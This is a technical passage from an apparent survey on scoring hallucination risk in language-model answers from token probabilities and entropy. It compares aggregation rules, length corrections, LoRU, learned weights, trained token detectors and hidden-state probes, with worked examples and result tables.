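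Averaging over the span therefore dilutes the signal. Suppose only the first of seven tokens is informative, with an AUROC of 0.8, and all the token scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. Averaging divides the gap between wrong and correct spans by 7 but divides the random variation only by √7, or about 2.6, so the AUROC falls to about 0.62. Real token scores depend on each other, so the exact loss will differ, but adding six uninformative tokens can't help. A claim with correct words before the error has even more uninformative tokens.

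Results for whole answers are consistent with this. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 uncertainty scores, partly on RAGTruth, where answers average 194 tokens. It grouped the answers by length so that long answers, which contain more errors, don't distort the comparison. For Mistral 7B, the sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability still had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75. For two of the Llama 2 models that Snel and Oh studied, both scores were near or below chance. Dilution may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why Mistral did better.

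### Temperature and greedy decoding

Token scores also depend on how the model chooses its words. Many systems adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature before drawing a token. At temperature T, the probability of candidate i becomes

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the leading candidates. If the eight candidates for Marsh's birth year are the only ones, "1962" has a probability of 0.19 at temperature 1, 0.27 at 0.5 and 0.81 at 0.1. Its surprisal falls from 1.64 at temperature 1 to 0.22 at 0.1, although the model hasn't changed. Claim-conditioned probability changes too, from 0.28 at temperature 1 to 0.36 at 0.5. A team should record the probabilities at temperature 1, even if it generates text at another temperature. It should also check which probabilities its software returns, because a threshold fitted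 to probabilities at one temperature won't work for those at another.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the surprisal of the written token shows how much probability the model gave its top candidate. When a model samples its tokens instead, a token can have high surprisal simply because the draw landed on an unlikely token.

Dentan and colleagues compared the probability of the written token with that of the most probable token at the same position. At the strict thresholds described above, precision was 0.45 for the written token and 0.69 for the most probable one, although their AUROCs were almost equal (0.66 and 0.67). On the larger set with automatic labels, the precisions were closer, at 0.85 and 0.88. Entropy, like the probability of the most probable token, doesn't depend on which token was sampled, and its precision on the human-labelled answers reached 0.70.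 Entropy is therefore a better starting point than surprisal for sampled answers if the monitor should flag only a few claims and be right about most of them.

### What access each score needs

| Score | Probabilities needed at each position | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | The written token | None |
| Entropy | The leading candidates (5 to 24 in the tests by Dentan and colleagues) | None |
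| Claim-conditioned probability | 5 to 10 alternative words | An inference model |
| Kernel Token Contradiction | 24 candidates | Neighbour counts for the model's own tokens |

When Fadeeva and colleagues cut the number of alternatives from ten to five, the AUROC of claim-conditioned probability fell by 0.02. Using more than eight brought no further improvement.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record all of these probabilities as the model writes an answer, or recover them afterward. Agnimo and colleagues gave each model the original prompt followed by its finished answer, and read off the probability of every token in the answer. Trained detectors, which use a model's internal activations, also require its weights.

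Commercial providers, which usually offer token probabilities as logarithms (log-probabilities or logprobs), have become more restrictive. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and according to its *Changelog* (2026), the model supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. OpenAI tells developers in *Using GPT-6* to remove both settings from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow "none", but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. These OpenAI models therefore provide token probabilities only with reasoning turned off.

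Even then, a provider may return the written token's probability without those of the alternatives. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported testing earlier OpenAI models with reasoning off. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the written token's log-probability, but requests for two or more candidates failed. In a later test, a request for 20 candidates succeeded on GPT-5.4 but failed on GPT-5.4 mini. When such requests fail, surprisal is the only score in the table that a team can compute.

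A monitor that relies on a provider's log-probabilities needs a fallback, because the provider can stop returning them, sometimes without warning. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether their absence from the newer models was a bug. The reply was that this was intended and that Gemini 3.X models no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reported that requests to two preview models had worked until that day and then produced an error.

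Even when all the probabilities are available, reasoning can also hide uncertainty from a monitor that scores only the final answer. If a model generates the year 1962 in its reasoning, it may copy the year into its answer with a probability close to 1. The uncertainty would then show up only in the reasoning, where the year first appeared.

A team choosing between scores should compare them on its own kind of task. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their 46 scores on four datasets and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average agreement was 0.09 to 0.13 for the same model on different datasets, compared with 0.30 to 0.71 for different models on the same dataset. A score that does well on biographies may therefore do poorly on summaries, even with the same model.

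## Fixed rules for combining token scores within a claim

A fixed rule combines the token scores within a claim, using the same formula for every claim. Fixed rules need no labelled examples, so they are the usual starting point. But each formula depends on an assumption about how an error affects the scores, such as whether it makes one token or many improbable.

### Six rules applied to the same claims

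The table shows the results of six rules for claim A, "Marsh was born in Leeds in 1962", which is false, and claim B, "She later moved to the coast", which is true. It also shows the results for claim A followed by 30 filler words, each with a probability of 0.98. The token probabilities are p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, and p<sub>(1)</sub> and p<sub>(2)</sub> are the two lowest. Lower values mean more risk under every rule.

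| Rule | Formula | Claim A (false) | Claim A with filler | Claim B (true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_i p_i$ | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Geometric mean | $(\prod_i p_i)^{1/n}$ | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Minimum | $\min_i p_i$ | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Mean of the two lowest | $\frac{1}{2}(p_{(1)} + p_{(2)})$ | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
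| Lowest adjacent pair | $\min_i \frac{1}{2}(p_i + p_{i+1})$ | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The short false claim comes out slightly riskier than the true one under the product and the minimum, and clearly riskier under the mean of the two lowest token scores. Under the other three rules, the true claim comes out riskier. The choice of formula alone can therefore reverse the order of two claims, though one invented pair can't show which rule is best.

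### The product and the means

Multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to adding the surprisals, which total 3.37 for claim A. Token probabilities reflect the choice of wording as well as correctness, so claim A's product of 0.034 doesn't mean it has a 3.4 percent chance of being correct. The product would be the chance that the whole claim is correct if each probability were the chance that a token is correct given that the earlier ones are. The tokens wouldn't need to be independent, because each probability is already conditional on the earlier tokens.

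The product counts every token as another chance of error, so it fails when claims differ in length. The filler words lower the product from 0.034 to 0.019, although none is doubtful. A correct passage of 167 words, each with a probability of 0.98, has the same product as claim A. Fisher's method, a classical way to combine p-values, also adds logarithms, but token probabilities are not p-values.

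Mean surprisal is the sum divided by the number of tokens, which gives 0.48 for claim A. Perplexity is e raised to the mean surprisal, here 1.62, and the geometric mean of the probabilities is 1 divided by the perplexity, or 0.62. All three rank claims identically. They suit cases where length is unrelated to risk and an error raises the surprisal of much of the claim. When the error is one word in a long claim, the other tokens keep the mean low. With the filler, claim A's mean surprisal falls to 0.11, so a monitor that flags values above 0.3 would miss the long version even though it would flag the short one.

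The product of token probabilities and the mean surprisal differ only in how they account for length, so they give the same ranking for claims with the same number of tokens.

The arithmetic mean of the probabilities limits how much one token can affect the score. If the probability of "1962" were 0.0001 instead of 0.12, the arithmetic mean for claim A would fall only from 0.75 to 0.74, while the geometric mean would fall from 0.62 to 0.22. This keeps a correct but rare name or odd spelling from sharply lowering the score, but it also means that a single wrong word barely lowers it, however improbable that word is.

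### The minimum and the worst few tokens

Scoring a claim by its minimum token probability, or equivalently its maximum surprisal, assumes that one token is enough to reveal an error. This works well for detecting wrong years and names, and predictable filler doesn't affect the score. But a harmless word choice can have an equally low probability, as "later" does in claim B.

Real filler also varies more than the filler in the example, and a longer claim has more chances to contain an improbable word. Suppose 1 percent of correct words have a probability below 0.12, independently of each other. The chance that a correct claim contains at least one such word is then 7 percent for a claim of 7 words and 31 percent for a claim of 37 words.

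Averaging the k worst token scores is a compromise between taking the minimum (k = 1) and taking the mean of the whole claim (k = n). It assumes that an error affects about k tokens. If k is too large, the average includes tokens unrelated to the error, and for a claim of k tokens or fewer it is the mean. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) combines the model's internal activations, rather than probabilities, at the five least probable tokens in a reasoning step, so that a single outlier doesn't decide the result. *LoRU* (2026) reports gains in multi-step reasoning from using selected uncertain tokens instead of a plain mean.

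### Lowest Span Confidence

The lowest adjacent pair comes from Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, who wanted a rule that neither averages an error away nor depends on one token. It works in three steps:

1. Join the tokens into words, and average the token probabilities within each word to get q<sub>k</sub> for word k.
2. Average the values of every two neighbouring words.
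3. Take the lowest of these averages and convert it into a risk score:

$$\text{risk} = -\ln \min_k \frac{q_k + q_{k+1}}{2}.$$

For claim A the lowest pair is "in 1962", and the risk is −ln 0.51 = 0.67.

The rule assumes that an error makes neighbouring words improbable, while a rare but correct word does not. It can work poorly for short facts, because a pair's average can't fall much below 0.5 if one of its words has a probability close to 1. Lowering the probability of "1962" from 0.12 to 0.0001 would lower the pair's average only from 0.51 to 0.45. The harmless pair "later moved" in claim B, at 0.38, would still look riskier.

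Averaging within words also makes a word split into several tokens, such as "happiness" in the earlier example, look more probable than it was. Qiao and colleagues tried arithmetic and geometric means within words and found only small differences, but neither mean gives the word's probability.

The lowest-pair rule was tested on whole answers, not on separate claims. Four models with seven to nine billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, and two automatic methods labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. The lowest pair had a higher AUROC than perplexity in 30 of 32 comparisons, and a higher AUROC than the minimum token probability in 25 of 32. With labels based on similarity of meaning, its average AUROC gain was 0.18 over perplexity and 0.05 over the minimum token probability.

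Most of the losses were on two datasets of short factual questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The minimum did better for Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 on Natural Questions, and for Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, where perplexity also did better. The remaining loss was for Mistral on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, under one of the two labelling methods. In additional tests, the minimum also scored higher on PopQA (0.82 against 0.81) and SimpleQA (0.62 against 0.52), though only one model was tested on SimpleQA.

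The next table compares more versions of the rule. The short answers come from the four datasets above, with labels based on similarity of meaning. The RAGTruth results use 899 longer answers from that collection, written by two Llama 2 models. FELM is a set of 847 human-labelled, open-ended answers in five domains, including science and mathematics. The probabilities for the FELM answers come from three models that did not write them.

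| Rule (AUROC) | Short answers | RAGTruth | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal or perplexity | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Lowest token | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Lowest word | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Mean of the two lowest words anywhere | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Lowest adjacent pair | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Lowest adjacent pair, geometric mean | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Lowest run of five words | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
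| Lowest sentence mean | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

On short answers, the two lowest-scoring words anywhere did best, so requiring them to be adjacent didn't help. On RAGTruth, the lowest-scoring adjacent pair did much better than the two lowest-scoring words anywhere, wider windows did better still, and the lowest sentence mean did best.

Replacing the arithmetic mean of the pair with a geometric mean barely changed the result on short answers, but on RAGTruth the AUROC fell by 0.20, to well below chance. If a word with a probability of 0.001 stands next to one with 0.98, their arithmetic mean is 0.49 and their geometric mean is 0.03. The geometric mean therefore behaves almost like the minimum, and a long answer is likely to contain at least one low-probability word even if it is correct.

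The RAGTruth result for the adjacent pair looks stronger than it is because it combines three tasks. The AUROC was 0.62 for answering questions, but only 0.50 for summaries and 0.49 for turning data into text. Qiao and colleagues also paired each wrong answer with correct ones of similar length from the same model and task. The wrong answer had the higher risk in 52 percent of the pairs, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

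The lowest pair is also a poor guide to where the error is. In the 411 RAGTruth answers with errors, it overlapped a passage that people had marked as wrong only 14 percent of the time. The lowest single token did so 1 percent of the time.

None of these rules can find an error that the model wrote confidently. Qiao and colleagues looked at wrong RAGTruth answers whose mean surprisal was no higher than that of a typical correct answer. With a threshold that flagged 10 percent of correct answers, the lowest pair caught 9 percent of these wrong answers, and perplexity caught none. One RAGTruth answer gave instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs that the supplied documents didn't support, yet its risk was among the lowest 1 percent.

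### Comparisons on claims

Two studies compared rules on parts of answers, and the results of both favour the product. Fadeeva and colleagues compared the product of raw probabilities with perplexity on biography claims in eight combinations of model and language. The gaps in AUROC were 0.01 to 0.05, and most were smaller than the reported margins of error, but the product scored higher in all eight combinations.

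They also tried four rules on claim-conditioned probability, using claims by Vicuna 13B. The AUROC was 0.66 for the product, 0.65 for the geometric mean, 0.65 for the arithmetic mean and 0.64 for the minimum, each with a margin of 0.03. These results are too close to rank the rules by AUROC. The minimum had a lower area under the precision-recall curve, at 0.13 compared with 0.21 to 0.22 for the others.

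For token entropy, however, Fadeeva and colleagues chose the maximum, which clearly beat alternatives such as the average and the minimum in preliminary experiments. This is consistent with their choice of the product for probabilities, because the product's counterpart for entropy would be the sum, which they don't mention among the alternatives.

Dentan and colleagues made the broader comparison in Kernel Token Contradiction, testing the mean, maximum, geometric mean and product on the 9,359 segments in their human-labelled answers. They applied the four rules to their own score and to claim-conditioned probability, entropy, two kinds of token probability and a further score that uses an inference model. They report that the product worked best for every score. However, they show the comparison only as curves and picked the best settings for each score on the same data, so the size of the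 advantage is uncertain.

Multiplying token scores works when a low score signals uncertainty, as with probabilities, because a low score pulls the product down. High entropy signals uncertainty, so multiplying raw entropies would let one confident token with an entropy near 0 hide a very uncertain one. One solution is to convert each entropy H into e<sup>−H</sup> before multiplying, which is equivalent to adding the entropies.

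### Length bias in both directions

Dividing by the number of tokens tends to overcorrect for the product's bias against long text. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertainty scores change with length in translation, news summaries and school mathematics problems, fitting a straight line to each score in 28 combinations of model and dataset. In all 28, total surprisal rose with length and mean surprisal fell, although two of the downward slopes were too small to distinguish from zero.

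For example, when Llama 3.1 8B translated German into English, the slope was 0.45 for total surprisal and −0.08 for mean surprisal, on normalized scales. For its news summaries, the slopes were 0.14 and −0.26, so the mean had the stronger bias there. Mean token entropy, which also divides by length, had a downward slope in every case too. This is probably because later tokens have more context and are easier to predict, so a long text has a low average even if its facts are no more reliable.

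Whether this matters depends on how quality changes with length. Translation quality had little consistent relation to length. Longer summaries were slightly more faithful to the article. Longer solutions to mathematics problems were more often wrong, but their lower mean surprisal makes them look safer.

Rules based on the worst token also have a length bias. For each rule, Qiao and colleagues set a threshold that caught 80 percent of wrong short answers, then compared false alarm rates for the shortest and longest quarters of the answers.

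| Rule | False alarms, shortest quarter | False alarms, longest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 57% | 54% |
| Lowest token | 40% | 67% |
| Lowest word | 25% | 77% |
| Lowest adjacent pair | 30% | 71% |

A single threshold on the lowest word score would flag about three times as many correct answers in the longest quarter of answers as in the shortest quarter.

Length can also distort the tests. On CoQA, perplexity had an AUROC of only 0.32 for Llama 2, so wrong answers usually had lower perplexity than correct ones. The labels may partly explain this. If the reference answer is a word or two, an automatic comparison can mark a correct answer as wrong because it is written as a full sentence, and full sentences tend to have low perplexity. A rule that assigns higher risk to longer answers would then score well without detecting more factual errors.

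### Correcting for length with UNCERTAINTY-LINE

Vashurin and colleagues correct the bias by removing the part of a score that length predicts. For an output y with |y| tokens and an uncertainty score u(y), they fit a straight line to a collection of outputs and subtract its prediction:

$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha |y| + \beta, \qquad u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y).$$

This correction needs no labels. Suppose the fitted line for total surprisal is 0.15 times the number of tokens plus 1. Claim A has 7 tokens and a total surprisal of 3.37. The line predicts 2.05, so its corrected score is 3.37 − 2.05 = 1.32. For a correct claim with 20 tokens and a total surprisal of 3.60, the line predicts 4.00, so the corrected score is −0.40. The raw scores rank the correct claim as riskier than Claim A, but the corrected scores rank it as less risky.

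If longer outputs really are better or worse, removing the whole trend throws away useful information. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line that predicts quality from length, using labelled outputs, and subtract that as well:

$$\hat{q}(y) = \delta |y| + \gamma, \qquad u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y) - \hat{q}(y).$$

If quality falls with length, subtracting the predicted quality again raises the risk assigned to long outputs. Uncertainty and quality should first be put on comparable scales, because subtracting a quality score between 0 and 1 hardly changes a total surprisal in the tens.

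They measured the effect with the prediction-rejection ratio, which shows how much the average quality improves as one discards the most uncertain outputs. A random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. The gains varied by task:

| Score | Translation | Summaries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total surprisal | +0.09 to +0.18 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Mean surprisal | +0.02 to +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
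| Mean token entropy | +0.03 to +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

The ranges for translation cover three measures of quality. In mathematics, the correction did not improve total surprisal, probably because total surprisal already rose with length and longer solutions were more often wrong. Mean surprisal had the opposite bias, and the correction raised its ratio from 0.30 to 0.38 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.25 to 0.36 for Gemma 2 9B.

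The correction doesn't always help. When Llama 3.1 8B translated from Finnish, the correction slightly lowered the ratio for mean token entropy on two of the three quality measures. Curves with more parameters sometimes did better than a straight line, but not consistently. All of these tests used whole outputs, so a team that scores claims should fit the line to its own claims and check that the correction improves the ranking. Longer claims may contain more facts and so be wrong more often, in which case the team needs the version with labels.

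### Why the experiments disagree

The length of the scored unit explains much of the conflict. Dentan and colleagues scored short segments and Fadeeva and colleagues scored single facts, so each unit could contain only a limited number of harmless tokens. An extra token in such a short unit is also more likely to be a content word that could be wrong, so it may be useful that the product assigns higher risk to longer claims. Qiao and colleagues scored whole answers and divided ordinary sequence probabilities by length, so their comparison with perplexity and the minimum doesn't test the product.

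The best rule also depends on how many improbable tokens an error produces. A wrong year may produce only one, which favours the minimum or the worst few tokens, while a wrong phrase can produce several in a row, which favours a window. But long errors don't fully explain why wide windows did well on RAGTruth, because Snel and Oh found that only the first token of a wrong passage carries much signal there, so including the later ones should dilute it. Wide windows may help mainly by smoothing out harmless improbable words, which are common in long answers.

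The choice of token score also affects how much harmless tokens lower or raise a claim's score. Claim-conditioned probability is at or near 1 for function words and for words like "later", so they barely lower a product. Raw probabilities are lower for both, and entropy is above 0 wherever there are several ways to continue. A product of claim-conditioned probabilities therefore drops less as claims get longer than a product of raw probabilities does. Claim-conditioned probability also leaves less irrelevant uncertainty to filter out with a maximum or a window.

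### When to use which rule

The product is the best-supported starting point for short claims, although its advantage is often small. The evidence for the other choices is weaker, especially where it comes from whole answers.

| Situation | Rule to try first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short claims or segments, scored by raw or claim-conditioned probability | Product | Gives long claims too much risk |
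| Short claims, scored by entropy | Maximum entropy | One harmless choice of words can cause a false alarm |
| Claims of very different lengths | Product with a length correction | Needs labels if error rates depend on length |
| Errors that usually affect one name, date or number | Minimum, or mean of the two lowest words | Flags rare but correct words, especially in long claims |
| Errors that spread over most of a claim | Mean surprisal | Hides a single wrong word |
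| Frequent odd tokens that are harmless | Lowest adjacent pair, with an arithmetic mean | Responds weakly to a single wrong word |
| Long answers that one can't divide into claims | Lowest run of five words, or lowest sentence mean | Ranks answers only moderately well |

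## Weighting tokens and learning the rule from labels

The fixed rules don't account for what each token means. A weighted rule gives some tokens more influence than others. Researchers have designed weights by hand from a token's meaning or its neighbours, or fitted them to labelled answers.

### Relevance weights: SAR and MARS

Two methods from 2024 weight tokens by how much they contribute to the meaning. Duan and colleagues introduced SAR, short for Shifting Attention to Relevance. Its token-level part deletes one token at a time and uses a similarity model to compare the shortened answer with the original. The token's relevance is 1 minus the similarity, so a token that hardly affects the meaning has a relevance near 0. SAR divides the relevances by their sum to get weights w<sub>i</sub>, and uses these to average the surprisals:

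$$\text{risk} = \sum_i w_i\,(-\ln p_i).$$

Bakman and colleagues introduced MARS, or Meaning-Aware Response Scoring, which puts the weights in the exponents of a product. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, write this form as

$$\text{confidence} = \prod_i p_i^{w_i}.$$

The negative logarithm of this product is the same weighted sum, so the two methods differ only in their weights. MARS divides half the weight equally among the tokens and the other half according to how important each phrase is for answering the question. It estimates a phrase's importance by masking it and checking whether the answer's meaning changes.

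Suppose the words of claim A, the false claim about Marsh, have relevance weights of 0.10, 0.02, 0.14, 0.02, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.40. The words of claim B, the true one, have weights of 0.10, 0.10, 0.35, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.40.

| Risk score | Claim A (false) | Claim B (true) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| SAR weights | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| MARS weights | 0.83 | 0.58 |

The plain mean ranks the true claim as riskier, and both weighted scores correct the order, mainly because "later" has a weight of only 0.10. But relevance doesn't measure truth. A rare but correct name is both important and improbable, so these weights make it look even riskier.

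### Why a plain average loses one informative token

Suppose an answer has n tokens, and an error raises the expected surprisal of only one of them, by δ. Each token's surprisal also varies by chance, with standard deviation σ and independently of the others. If the weights sum to 1 and the informative token has weight w<sub>1</sub>, the error raises the weighted average by w<sub>1</sub>δ. The ratio of this signal to the standard deviation of the average is

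$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\cdot\frac{w_1}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}.$$

With equal weights of 1/n, the ratio is δ/(σ√n). In the earlier example of a seven-token phrase, averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.62. Under the same assumptions, averaging over 100 tokens lowers it to 0.53. Raising the informative token's weight from 1 to 10 percent, and dividing the rest equally among the other tokens, increases the AUROC to 0.73.

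Positive correlation between tokens makes the loss worse. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the plain average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr],$$

which levels off near ρσ² as n grows, while the signal keeps shrinking as δ/n. With a correlation of 0.1, the AUROC for 100 tokens drops to 0.51.

In *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) derive the same two rates for training rewards that average over the tokens of a reference answer. The signal shrinks as 1/√n when the noise is independent and as 1/n when it is positively correlated. In the answers they inspected, typically only 2 to 3 percent of tokens reflected the quality of the model's reasoning, so one informative token in 100 is not an extreme case.

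Correlation also offers a remedy. If nearby tokens share much of their noise, comparing a token with its neighbours removes part of it.

### Local Relative Uncertainty

The November 2026 paper *LoRU* makes this comparison with a method called Local Relative Uncertainty. The method is based on measurements of how token uncertainties depend on each other and how earlier text changes the uncertainty of a later answer.

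For the first, the researchers computed the entropy at every token of reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-4B, and correlated values up to 100 tokens apart. After they removed each answer's overall level and a linear trend with position, the correlation was strongest between adjacent tokens and faded within a few tokens. They also measured whole reasoning steps, using the mean surprisal of each step in 100 answers by Qwen3.6-27B:

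| Distance in steps | Correlation | Correlation after subtracting each answer's mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

Much of the long-range correlation therefore comes from some answers being more uncertain than others throughout. The subtraction itself lowers correlations in short answers, so the last column may understate the dependence within an answer.

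The second measurement used two-step questions. The researchers fixed the answer to the first step, making it correct, wrong but similar to the correct one, or wrong and dissimilar. Llama 3.1 8B then wrote an answer to the second step. The researchers scored this answer twice, once after the earlier reasoning and once after a direct question. In 64 percent of 1,042 cases, the earlier reasoning made the answer more probable. On average, the answer's mean surprisal fell by 0.30, which corresponds to multiplying each token's probability by about 1.35. The shift was not reliably smaller after a dissimilar wrong answer than after a correct one. The same answer can therefore pass a fixed threshold in one context and fail it in another, even when the earlier text that raised its probability is false.

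The method replaces the fixed threshold with a rank. For each token t, it finds the share of the previous W tokens that had lower uncertainty, counting ties as half:

$$r_t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{i=t-W}^{t-1}\left[\mathbb{1}(a_i<a_t)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}(a_i=a_t)\right].$$

Here a is the uncertainty used for ranking, and W is 20. If 18 of the previous 20 tokens had lower entropy and one had the same, the rank is 18.5/20, or 0.925. The ranks determine which tokens count, but the final score still uses the original uncertainties. The paper tests three ways of doing this:

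- **ScanTop** finds the run of five tokens with the highest average rank and averages their uncertainties.
- **PartitionTop** cuts the answer into blocks of 20 tokens, takes the highest-ranked token from each block and averages the uncertainties of these tokens.
- **WeightedAgg** ranks all the tokens in a sentence against the 20 tokens before it. The average rank becomes the weight of that sentence in an average over the whole answer.

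The tests covered three models and three sets of reasoning tasks: competition mathematics, four-step factual questions, and questions designed for web search, which the models answered without searching. The best of the three versions improved the AUROC in 76.9 percent of the 65 settings, with an average relative gain of 5.5 percent. These figures overstate the gain a team could expect, because they use whichever version did best in each setting, and a team would have to choose one in advance.

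PartitionTop was the most consistent version on the four-step questions, with gains in 14 of 15 comparisons. Some of these gains only moved a score from below chance to above it. With Qwen3.5-4B, for example, the AUROC of mean surprisal rose from 0.48 to 0.53.

ScanTop also did poorly in a further test with entropy. Its AUROC, averaged over nine combinations of model and task, was 0.54, the same as for a run of five tokens chosen at random. Plain mean entropy reached 0.62, and the mean of the five-token run with the highest entropy reached 0.63. When ScanTop selected the step for a score based on sudden rises in surprisal, the average was 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the original score, but this difference was within the margin of error.

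All these tests were on final answers to reasoning tasks, so they don't show whether local ranks help with claims. The method also can't rank the first 20 tokens of an answer, so it couldn't rank any in the two sentences about Marsh, which have 13 tokens in total. In a longer biography, a team could rank each claim's tokens against the preceding text, but it should compare the result with the plain product before adopting the method.

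### Learning weights from labelled answers

A scoring function can learn which tokens matter from labelled answers instead of relying on assumptions. An early example is LARS, which Yaldiz and colleagues introduced in 2024. It uses a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, trained on answers labelled right or wrong. The transformer takes the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities as input and predicts whether the answer is correct. Because its input includes the words, such a model can learn that an improbable "later" is harmless. It can also learn that answers about some subject are usually wrong, which would raise its test score without helping it distinguish correct from incorrect answers within that subject.

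*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka et al., 2025) uses a much simpler model that does not take the words as input. It starts from the average token entropy, which the paper calls the entropy production rate. At each position, the k-th most probable candidate contributes −p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub> to the entropy. For each rank k from 1 to 15, the method records the average and the maximum of this contribution over the answer. Logistic regression then uses the labels to fit a weight to each of these 30 features, and these weights determine how much the rule resembles a mean and how much a maximum.

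To produce the training labels, another language model compared answers to TriviaQA questions with the reference answers. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 95.7 percent of 1,333 examples. The researchers did not split answers to the same question between the training and test data. They then applied the fitted rules, without new labels, to another set of questions and to a financial report.

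| AUROC, mean entropy → learned rule | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Financial report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| Falcon3 10B | 0.75 → 0.84 | 0.68 → 0.73 | 0.83 → 0.89 |
| Phi-4 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.65 → 0.67 | 0.91 → 0.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.81 → 0.86 | 0.65 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.82 |

The learned rule improved every result, but on WebQuestions the gain was small for two of the four models, and the AUROCs were much lower than on TriviaQA. The financial test used only 50 questions about one report. It tested whether the score separated answers written without the relevant pages from answers written with them, which is different from detecting errors because an answer written without the pages may still be correct. Moslonka and colleagues report that the method sometimes flags uncertainty about style, especially at the start of an answer.

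### Trained token detectors

A detector can also learn to score each token directly. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to read a finished answer and estimate the probability that each token belongs to an error. The detector doesn't use the token probabilities of the model that wrote the answer.

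Four language models supplied the training labels by marking errors in mathematics solutions from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers learned a weight for each model from a small set labelled by GPT-5 and o3. On wrong solutions, these weights raised the combined labels' F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and the share of wrong tokens found) from 0.60 to 0.78. Because wrong tokens are rare, the researchers also gave them more weight during training.

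On wrong solutions to the MATH-500 problems, the smallest detector had an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.10 for the same model before training. The largest reached 0.65 and left 98.7 percent of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged. Its performance dropped on other kinds of answers:

| F1 of the largest detector on wrong answers | Trained on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics | Trained on mathematics and code from both models |
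|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, code (two test sets) | 0.49, 0.41 | 0.74, 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, mathematics | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code (two test sets) | 0.22, 0.28 | 0.68, 0.57 |

New code examples greatly improved error detection in code, but new math solutions from Gemini hardly improved detection of its math errors. More labels from the target model therefore don't always solve a transfer problem.

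### Probes on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each token. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on the entity labels that Claude 4 Sonnet produced by web search. For the hidden state h<sub>i</sub> at token i, near the model's last layer, the linear probe outputs

$$p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h}_i+b)}}.$$

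An entity's score is the highest p<sub>i</sub> among its tokens. Training gradually shifts from using a label for every token to using one label for the entity, applied to this maximum. If the year in "born in 2002" is wrong, the probe can then give the digits a high score without having to give "born" one too.

The researchers also tested a stronger version that trains small additions to the model's own weights, known as LoRA adapters. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROCs were:

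| Test set | Perplexity | Entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (whole solutions) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

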